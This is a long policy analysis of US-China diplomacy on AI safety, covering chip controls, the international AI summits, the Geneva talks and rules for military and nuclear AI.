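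The case for a trade is better than that refusal suggests. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so China would need a continuing supply. Washington could stop deliveries if Beijing broke its word. Inspectors would know where the chips were, which would make large training runs easier to check. In the simple game described earlier, China would also lose less by restraining itself alone if the controls were lifted, so it would need less trust in Washington to do so.

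If Washington relaxed its chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety tests, it would need to trust Beijing more, because it would have given up some of its protection against a Chinese breach. Chips that had already arrived would keep working after deliveries stopped, and a Chinese laboratory could train a dangerous model on them before inspectors noticed anything wrong. China has its own reasons to test models that might escape control or help terrorists, and the offer would give Beijing a motive to delay tests it would otherwise have run anyway. Many Chinese officials also regard the controls as illegitimate and would not want to make concessions to have them lifted.

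The H200 decision weakened the idea further. Washington agreed to the sale of a powerful chip without asking for anything on AI safety, and Beijing was not sure it wanted the chip. A future administration could still attach a safety condition to a licence, since the January 2026 rule already requires exporters to certify how Chinese buyers will secure the chips and who will use them remotely. Requiring those buyers to test their largest models for dangerous abilities would be a modest addition, and the Chinese government would only have to not forbid the tests.

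## China at the Bletchley summit and in later AI forums

In the autumn of 2023 Washington and Beijing had no official talks on AI, but both attended the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The summit took place two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls, and by then China had published its own plan for governing AI. Since 2023 the two countries have met at the United Nations and at summits hosted by other governments, but each has also set up organisations that the other has not joined.

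### Britain's invitation

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. On 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China had been invited. According to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, he argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded a leading AI country.

Britain invited China to the summit shortly after newspapers revealed the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The researcher denied spying, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* lists the case among several security rows straining relations with Beijing. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted China excluded because it was not part of the "free world", and said that engaging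 with it made Britain look weak.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in October asking him to withdraw China's invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, quotes her view that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also reminded Sunak that Britain had already decided to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. The Independent reported that she also said "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything the summit agreed. Duncan Smith's objection would rule out almost any meeting with Beijing, but her claim about compliance matters only if a meeting produces promises that a government could break.

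Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted the same day that he could not be completely certain Chinese officials would come, although Beijing had accepted the invitation, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

Britain's allies Japan, the United States and the European Union also had doubts about inviting China, according to Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a brief digest of press reports. The G7 group of rich democracies was then drafting a code of conduct for AI developers, which it published two days before the summit, so its members may have preferred to settle their position before negotiating with China. Britain compromised by inviting China to only parts of the summit, as CADE's *UK defends decision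 to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit* reported. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argued that the summit could strengthen Britain's position in AI governance, but only if Britain handled China delicately.

### What China signed, and what it missed

Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent also took part. According to Dao Insights, Wu was a fairly junior choice, since the United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and the European Commission sent Ursula von der Leyen. On the first morning he shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, whose department had issued the new chip rule. He told delegates that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI.

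That day 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union published a joint declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories accept that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They are particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they say that companies building the most powerful systems have an especially strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

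In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments promised only to identify shared AI risks, build a scientific understanding of them, develop their own policies, which could differ according to national circumstances, support international research on frontier AI safety, and meet again in 2024. The declaration sets no limits on AI models and gives nobody the power to inspect them, so China could hardly have broken it in the way Truss feared.

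The more practical agreement came on the second day, without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union, and ten companies as participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They agreed that governments and developers should work together on testing new models before and after release. Wu did not attend that day, and the list includes no Chinese company.

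The testing agreement excluded China, so it did nothing to bring Alibaba and Tencent, which were building their own large models, under comparable tests. But Britain would have struggled to persuade American companies to open their models to officials if a Chinese delegation had been in the room. Sunak got a declaration that China had signed and a testing arrangement that the companies could accept. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought he had reason to be satisfied, but warned that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to leadership.

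### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and one day after the new American chip rule, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it calls for risk-based testing and human control of AI.

The Initiative's political aims were different. It asks countries to discuss creating an international AI institution within the United Nations framework and to give developing countries a greater say. It holds that every state has an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of its size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups and ideological lines that keep other countries from developing the technology, as well as one-sided measures that disrupt supply chains.

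Those last passages closely describe the American chip controls without naming them. The passages served Beijing's interests because, if the world accepted them, Washington would have to justify withholding chips from China. They also appeal to governments that never had a quarrel with Washington. Most countries build no frontier models, own few advanced chips and were not invited to Bletchley. These countries have reason to ask why twenty-eight governments should define the dangers of a technology that everyone will use.

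Western critics are concerned that the Initiative asks companies to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they operate, which in China's case include censorship laws. A rule that protected every government's choices equally would do little for citizens whose government used AI to watch them. The UN is also slow and often divided, but American critics who raise this have to explain why a smaller group without China would deal better with dangers that a Chinese model could cause.

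### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed Bletchley. (Governments discuss military AI at separate summits.) The two rivals did not sign consistently.

| Meeting | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement, 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
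| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, about 60 signatories | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration, more than 80 signatories | Signed | Signed |

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met online without China and issued the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from a larger group, including China, met in person the next day. Their statement, which China did not sign, went further than Bletchley because it included a call for governments to work with companies to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe.

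One Chinese company, the Beijing developer Zhipu AI, was among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety policy defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. About a dozen companies had published a policy by the spring of 2025, but none of them was Chinese. By then the Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, saying that it helped China's military modernisation. The blacklisting does not excuse Zhipu from publishing a policy, but it did not encourage other Chinese companies to join Western safety schemes.

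The Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump returned to office. France and India, the joint chairs, broadened the subject beyond safety to include jobs, energy and access to AI. China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing and signed the summit's statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that countries which took technology from authoritarian governments would regret it. The United States and Britain, which had started the summits, refused to sign. Britain said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

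The United States and China again signed the same declaration in New Delhi. It dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic benefits, and its safety provisions were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but he could endorse the declaration because it set no binding rules.

The American position changed more because of the presidential election than because of China. US–China relations were no better in November 2023 than in February 2025, but Biden's officials wanted a safety agreement and Trump's did not. It is less clear why China signed some statements and not others. It signed in Paris and New Delhi, where the hosts stressed development and equal access, but not in Seoul, where much of the ministers' text centered on the work of safety institutes in other countries.

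### The network of AI safety institutes

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test frontier models, and other countries followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect these institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU as members. The members began to test models jointly so that their results would be comparable across countries.

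China was not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had no single institute that could join, because several universities, laboratories and state bodies shared the work. In February 2025 a group of them presented themselves in Paris as the China AI Safety and Development Association, intended as a counterpart for foreign institutes. This removed one practical obstacle to Chinese membership, but the political obstacle remained.

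The Trump administration then changed the American institute's purpose. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was told to guard American companies against foreign regulation and to assess the AI systems of adversaries. That September it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. Some of the findings may well be right, but a Chinese institute asked to share its methods with the centre could expect them to appear in a report on Chinese weaknesses. At the end of 2025 the network also replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

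### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments cooperated more easily at the UN, where in 2024 each co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution proposed by the other. On 21 March the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, sponsored by more than 120 countries. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build up their ability to use AI, sponsored by more than 140. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

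The American text emphasises human rights and calls on governments not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. The Chinese text emphasises training, infrastructure and aid, and calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing can cite against the chip controls. Both texts cover only civilian AI, and neither is binding. Each government therefore sponsored a few phrases it disliked, but avoided the embarrassment of opposing a text that developing countries wanted.

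This exchange did not last. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The following month Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

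### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government meanwhile proposed an organisation of its own on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the international channel of China's state broadcaster. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it is based. The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The next day Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years.

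Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members. On 9 November the business outlet Yicai (2026) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026).

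It is less clear whether the agreement is legally in force. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force, but says that the Russian decree took effect on the same day, so it may have confused the two dates. WAICO has nevertheless begun to meet. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and complained about restrictions on technology, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian diplomat also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war against his country.

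WAICO is somewhat at odds with the Initiative of 2023, in which Beijing wanted the UN at the centre. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, while China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls it a push to shape governance outside the UN system. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. He added that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. That remark fits the American-led network better than WAICO, but it could also apply to an organisation that China dominates.

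*Waico*, a commentary in Singapore's *Business Times*, reports that no member of the G7 or the EU had signed by the autumn and that many in the West dismiss the organisation as theatre. It argues that WAICO could still shape how AI is used in much of the world without formal authority. This is plausible, because officials who learn AI on Chinese courses, with Chinese models that anyone can download, may adopt Chinese technical standards without a treaty requiring it. It is less clear whether WAICO will do anything about the dangers of frontier AI, since most of its members build no such models and joined for access to them.

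Shortly before the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, citing the South China Morning Post, also reports that observers regard WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of AI and chips against China. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

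### Trump and Xi at APEC

In his speech to the other leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle super intelligence and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. He did not say who should manage them, though rejecting global regulation leaves national governments, companies and agreements between particular countries as the options.

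Xi met Trump the same day and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that in China's account of the meeting, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism. The Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda reported that APEC's 21 economies also adopted a text setting common rules for AI. "Rules" is almost certainly too strong, because APEC works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members.

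*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest version of the Chinese case for a UN-centred system. Zeng Yi directs a Beijing institute for AI safety, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, and the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation close to the Chinese government, published the report. It mainly argues that data and models cross borders, so the risks reach every country and none can contain them through its own laws. It adds that a patchwork of rules leaves gaps, and that the UN is the one body to which every country already belongs. The report also accuses some countries of using export controls in a zero-sum contest that makes others less willing to cooperate.

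To show the urgency, the report cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor that collects news stories, so part of the rise reflects journalists' growing interest in AI. The report's argument about borders does not depend on these figures, but the report is weaker on how the UN would get an American or Chinese laboratory to comply, especially when one of the two governments votes against even a scientific panel.

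### What a host can do, and what a signature was worth

Rivals can meet more easily when another country hosts. Neither Washington nor Beijing had to ask the other for the Bletchley meeting or offer anything in return. Beijing could have stayed away to protest against the chip rule, but it would also have snubbed Britain and the other guests. Bletchley was a weak test of how much a host helps, because in October 2023 Beijing was also preparing for Xi's meeting with Biden at Woodside. A summit held just after a crisis over Taiwan would be a stronger test.

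Hosts can also divide a meeting, as Britain did, so that China can join a general statement without attending the sessions where companies discuss their models. They can also ask scientists for evidence that neither China nor the United States controls. The Bletchley participants commissioned an international report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an expert panel that included Chinese and American members.

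Unlike a single summit host, the UN can give a say to countries that build no frontier models but would suffer if one caused a disaster. Their votes also put pressure on the great powers. The resolutions of 2024 passed without opposition partly because neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to disappoint these countries. But that pressure is weak when a government does not mind being outvoted, as the vote of 117 to 2 showed. Neither the UN nor a summit host can inspect an American data centre or lift a chip control.

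The declarations that both China and the United States supported contain almost no commitments that either could break, and they give neither country a way to check on the other or respond to a breach. When governments arranged practical work, such as joint testing, either China or the United States was absent. The United States and Britain also faced no penalty for changing course when they refused to sign in Paris.

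The signatures did have some value as statements of opinion. In November 2023 many people in Washington doubted that Beijing took catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and the Bletchley Declaration gave them a statement, signed by China, that it did. China has since issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it updated in 2025, and Zeng and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines on the risk of losing control of the technology. Beijing might have written these documents without the summit, but they make it harder to argue that China signed the declaration only for show.

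Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027 and could include Chinese experts in a session on testing, which Britain avoided doing. Without showing each other any models, the experts could compare how they measure one danger that neither the United States nor China wants to spread, such as AI help with biological weapons, and publish only the method. The Trump administration might accept this more easily than another declaration because it would involve measurement rather than global rules.

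## The Woodside summit and the Geneva talks on AI

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold bilateral talks on AI, two weeks after their delegations signed the Bletchley Declaration. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and there was no second round for more than two years. Britain had arranged the agenda at Bletchley, but the Geneva talks had no such host, and the two sides disagreed about what the talks were for.

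### The visits that led to Woodside

Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi in Vienna in May 2023, three months after the balloon incident. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, reports that Beijing trusted this channel, and credits it with restarting relations. Blinken went to Beijing in June. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, followed in July, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in late August.

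These visits produced few agreements at the time, and Kerry went home without one, but they were valuable because officials kept meeting afterwards. Yellen's trip led to two working groups, one on economic policy and one on finance, which first met in late October. Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, published a joint statement on 14 November that committed both countries to work together on cutting methane. Raimondo told Premier Li Qiang that Washington wanted to work with China on AI as well as on climate change and fentanyl, and she and Wang Wentao set up a group on commercial disputes.

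Xi had already talked with Kissinger, whom he invited to Beijing that July, about the need for a long-term dialogue on AI. Robert Hormats, who advised Kissinger on the trip, said that Kissinger wanted to be sure AI was on the agenda and that the Chinese agreed, according to *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry from spiralling*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint.

In the autumn Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta, and Xi's 80-minute meeting with six American senators from both parties made it politically easier for Biden to receive him. Wang visited Washington at the end of October and met Biden. Washington tightened its chip controls during these preparations, but Beijing did not call off the summit. Yukon Huang, an economist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought that a disappointing economic recovery had weakened Xi's standing at home and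 that the meeting was a chance to improve it (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023, *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*).

### What the presidents agreed

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They agreed to reopen the military channels that Beijing had closed in August 2022. Biden told reporters that he and Xi had each promised to take the other's calls, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023). Xi had refused a call from Biden after the balloon incident, according to the Pacific Forum. Biden again described Xi as a dictator at the end of the news conference, but this time the agreements remained in place.

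The two governments made a trade on fentanyl. In June Chinese officials had told Blinken that he was asking China to take medicine for America's illness. At Woodside Xi agreed to act against suppliers of the chemicals used to make the drug and to set up a working group. The next day the Commerce Department removed a Chinese police institute for forensic science from its trade blacklist. It had listed the institute in 2020 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and its reasons had not changed. China then resumed reporting incidents to an international drug-control database after nearly three years. Linking the two issues produced cooperation because Washington held something specific that Beijing wanted and was willing to give it up, even though this weakened its position on human rights.

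The agreement on AI contained no such exchange, and the two governments described it differently. The White House said the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". Biden told reporters that experts from both countries would discuss risk and safety.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) includes government talks on AI in a list of areas for "dialogue and cooperation", without mentioning risk or safety. In the same account, Xi names AI and climate change as emerging fields in which the two countries have common interests. Wang Yi's summary for the press, the ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), lists the AI talks alongside climate under global governance, separately from the military and security items.

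The difference mattered because officials take their instructions from such texts. Under the American text, officials would have gone to the talks to discuss the risks of advanced models, while the Chinese text let diplomats raise anything to do with AI. In the ministry's account, Xi also complained that American export controls deprive the Chinese people of their right to development. The looser Chinese wording may have made agreement possible, but it postponed the argument over the agenda until the delegations met.

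The American aims were also more specific than the White House disclosed. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for Biden's National Security Council, told the Wall Street Journal that Washington wanted a recurring dialogue and an understanding that neither government would connect AI to the command of nuclear weapons.

### Seven hours in Geneva

The first meeting took six months to arrange. In January 2024 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, told the Financial Times that the two countries could work together to reduce the risks of AI and assess its capabilities. Wang Wenbin, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, replied that AI required a coordinated response, not decoupling or cutting supply chains, according to Asia News Network's *Hopes expressed for US-China collaboration on AI* (2024). Beijing had therefore publicly tied AI cooperation to the chip dispute four months before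 Geneva. In the same article, Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies said that Washington was handling safety and chips on "entirely separate tracks" with little or no scope for trade-offs. He expected the two sides to agree only on the minimum both could accept, mostly about military dangers.

The talks went ahead on 14 May 2024, the day that Biden announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel.

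Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked mainly on technology, led the American delegation. According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the agencies that govern AI. Doshi thought that having diplomats in charge limited the substance of the exchange.

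Before the meeting, a senior American official said the aim was to learn how each side defined risk and safety, according to GigaLaw's *U.S., China to Discuss AI Risks Over High-Level Talks in Geneva*. A China specialist at Carnegie told Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* that Beijing wanted to strengthen its reputation as a responsible power in international governance.

The most detailed account of the meeting appeared two years later in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four attendees said that the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan, who had sent the American delegation, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. According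 to the article, he also thought that Xi and Wang Yi had sincerely authorised the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, similarly writes that the Americans came for a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks and the Chinese came to get the controls lifted.

According to Project Syndicate, American officials publicly stressed after the Geneva talks that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and complained that China was misusing it. Chinese officials said AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, called for the United Nations to take a leading role, and objected to the export controls.

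Most of the named witnesses are Americans who served under Biden and had reason to blame the Chinese side. The Chinese position was more reasonable than they make it sound. Many Chinese experts on AI governance suspected that Washington wanted to lock China into second place. They saw a loss of control over AI as a distant possibility, whereas US chip export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. The Americans also accused China of misusing AI, which Chinese officials were as unwilling to discuss as the Americans were to discuss chips.

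Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. When Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, he listed the meeting of experts among the achievements of the year since Woodside, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024). The two leaders also issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons after more than a year of negotiation.

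### What analysts had advised

Much of what went wrong in Geneva had been foreseeable since Woodside. Brookings' commentary *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives the talks could become another forum for "ritual airing of grievances". One difficulty was that officials used "AI" to mean everything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse. The roadmap recommended that the talks cover three practical subjects: expectations about military uses, starting with human control of nuclear launches; ways to share data, such as on disease and climate, without giving away secrets; and compatible methods of labelling what AI systems generate.

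It also recommended that each side avoid one subject. Beijing should not use the channel to reopen export controls, because Washington would not discuss them, and Washington should not use it to condemn Chinese surveillance. In Geneva the Chinese raised export controls, and the Americans made a criticism close to the one about surveillance. The advice was a sound way to keep the meeting productive, but it required more of Beijing, which had to set aside a measure aimed at its own AI industry, than of Washington, which only had to hold back a criticism.

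For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own audience. Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked each passage that concerned a particular risk or a way of governing AI. This gave them 430 quotations, which they sorted using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database.

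They then rated the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the passages agreed, moderate if there were also clear differences, and weak if most of the evidence showed different understandings or priorities. Two researchers rated each topic separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who cannot find out how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI itself to improve safety; consulting companies, scholars and others |
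| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs such as chips; legal liability; pilot schemes |

These ratings help explain the failure in Geneva. The strongest agreement on risks concerned ordinary product safety, which is not usually a subject for national security officials. The Americans had come to talk about dangerous capabilities, where the overlap was only moderate. American documents discussed at length whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon. One Chinese standard mentioned AI's use in making chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. A Chinese state-linked institute did test models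 on hazardous chemicals, but it classified those tests under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Limits on inputs, the category that includes export controls, were among the topics with the least agreement.

Siddiqui and colleagues still recommended that the governments talk about dangerous capabilities, particularly how to test for them and how to keep them from terrorists and criminals. Both countries worried that someone might steal a trained model's files, and both would suffer if a criminal group obtained them. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested leaving reliability and similar matters to technical standards bodies, and wanted American industry to include Chinese companies in its work on labelling AI-generated content.

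Two weaknesses limit how far the study can guide diplomats. Of its 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 accounts for much of that material. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Almost half of the 241 Chinese quotations came from companies, which influence Beijing's policy but do not make it. Agreement on paper is also weak evidence of what officials will discuss with a rival.

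### Why there was no second round

When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments were still planning to meet again. They did not agree to resume talks until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and progress was still slow four months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

The change of president in Washington explains most of the gap between the Geneva talks and the agreement to resume them, since Trump was in office for about sixteen of those twenty-four months. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem interested. The same administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, most likely because the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both capitals. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the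 Center for Strategic and International Studies said that spring, there was "almost no support" among policymakers for formal discussions with China, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

Trump's election cannot explain the lack of progress in the eight months between Geneva and his inauguration. The Geneva talks took place less than six months before the vote, and Beijing may have seen little point in negotiating with an administration that might soon be gone. But Xi was willing to conclude the nuclear statement with Biden after Trump had won, so the approaching handover did not prevent all agreement. If Sullivan is right that Chinese leaders saw the dialogue as a long process, they had no reason to hurry, and the Americans could not offer them one.

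The mismatch between the two agendas explains why the Geneva talks achieved so little, and it probably made a second meeting less attractive to both sides, but it does not show that another meeting was impossible. Governments often keep meeting after a fruitless first round, as they did for years over nuclear testing, and the nuclear statement shows that the same officials could agree on a narrow question while disagreeing about AI in general.

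The chip dispute explains the lapse in the talks less well than its prominence in Geneva suggests. The chip controls were in force both when Xi agreed to the talks and when he agreed to resume them, and the talks did not resume after Washington decided in 2025 to allow some chip sales. The dispute did prevent a bargain like the one on fentanyl. According to Singer, Washington refused to trade chips for safety commitments in 2024, and he thinks it should refuse again. Chinese diplomats therefore had no prospect of getting what they most wanted by returning to the talks.

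The United States lacked a clear Chinese counterpart, a problem Matt Sheehan of Carnegie had foreseen the day after Woodside. The Cyberspace Administration had drafted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Bletchley, and Chinese leaders had not made clear which of them would speak for China. They eventually gave the job to the foreign ministry instead. Doshi took this as a sign that Beijing was not serious, and admitted that the Americans should have pressed harder. Project Syndicate has a different explanation, that Party leaders considered talks with Washington too important to leave to technical experts. If so, Beijing saw the talks as part of its overall relations with the United States, which would also explain why the conversation moved so quickly to chips.

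A technical counterpart might have made a second meeting more useful, but the lack of one did not determine whether the meeting took place. When the two governments prepared to resume talks in May 2026, Bessent's Treasury led for the Americans, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, handled the preparations in Beijing. The American side was no longer led by technology specialists either, as it had been in Geneva.

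## Rules for military AI and nuclear command

While the Geneva talks on AI stalled, American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating a much smaller promise that people, not software, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made it in Lima in November 2024. Sullivan calls it the two countries' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. The public effort to win such promises from other governments had begun in The Hague in February 2023, less than two weeks after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon.

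### Two documents in The Hague

On 15 and 16 February 2023 the Dutch and South Korean governments hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at the end. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), published in a legal journal, gives the number as 57 and reports that India, Israel, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse it.

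The call to action has 25 non-binding points. The signatories asked governments to share good practice, write national policies, and ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable" when armed forces use AI in decisions, according to Courthouse News. Human rights experts complained that the text did not address drones that kill without human intervention or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict.

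On the second day of the summit, the US State Department published its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists all twelve of its practices for armed forces. They include reviewing the legality of AI systems, having senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, testing them rigorously, and being able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. These practices were also voluntary, but outsiders could at least ask whether a government was following them.

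One of the twelve practices was for governments to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made the same commitment with Britain and France in August 2022 and was now asking other countries to adopt it. The word "informing" extended the clause to the warnings and analysis that a leader receives before deciding. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* noted that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated a month earlier, had not mentioned nuclear weapons.

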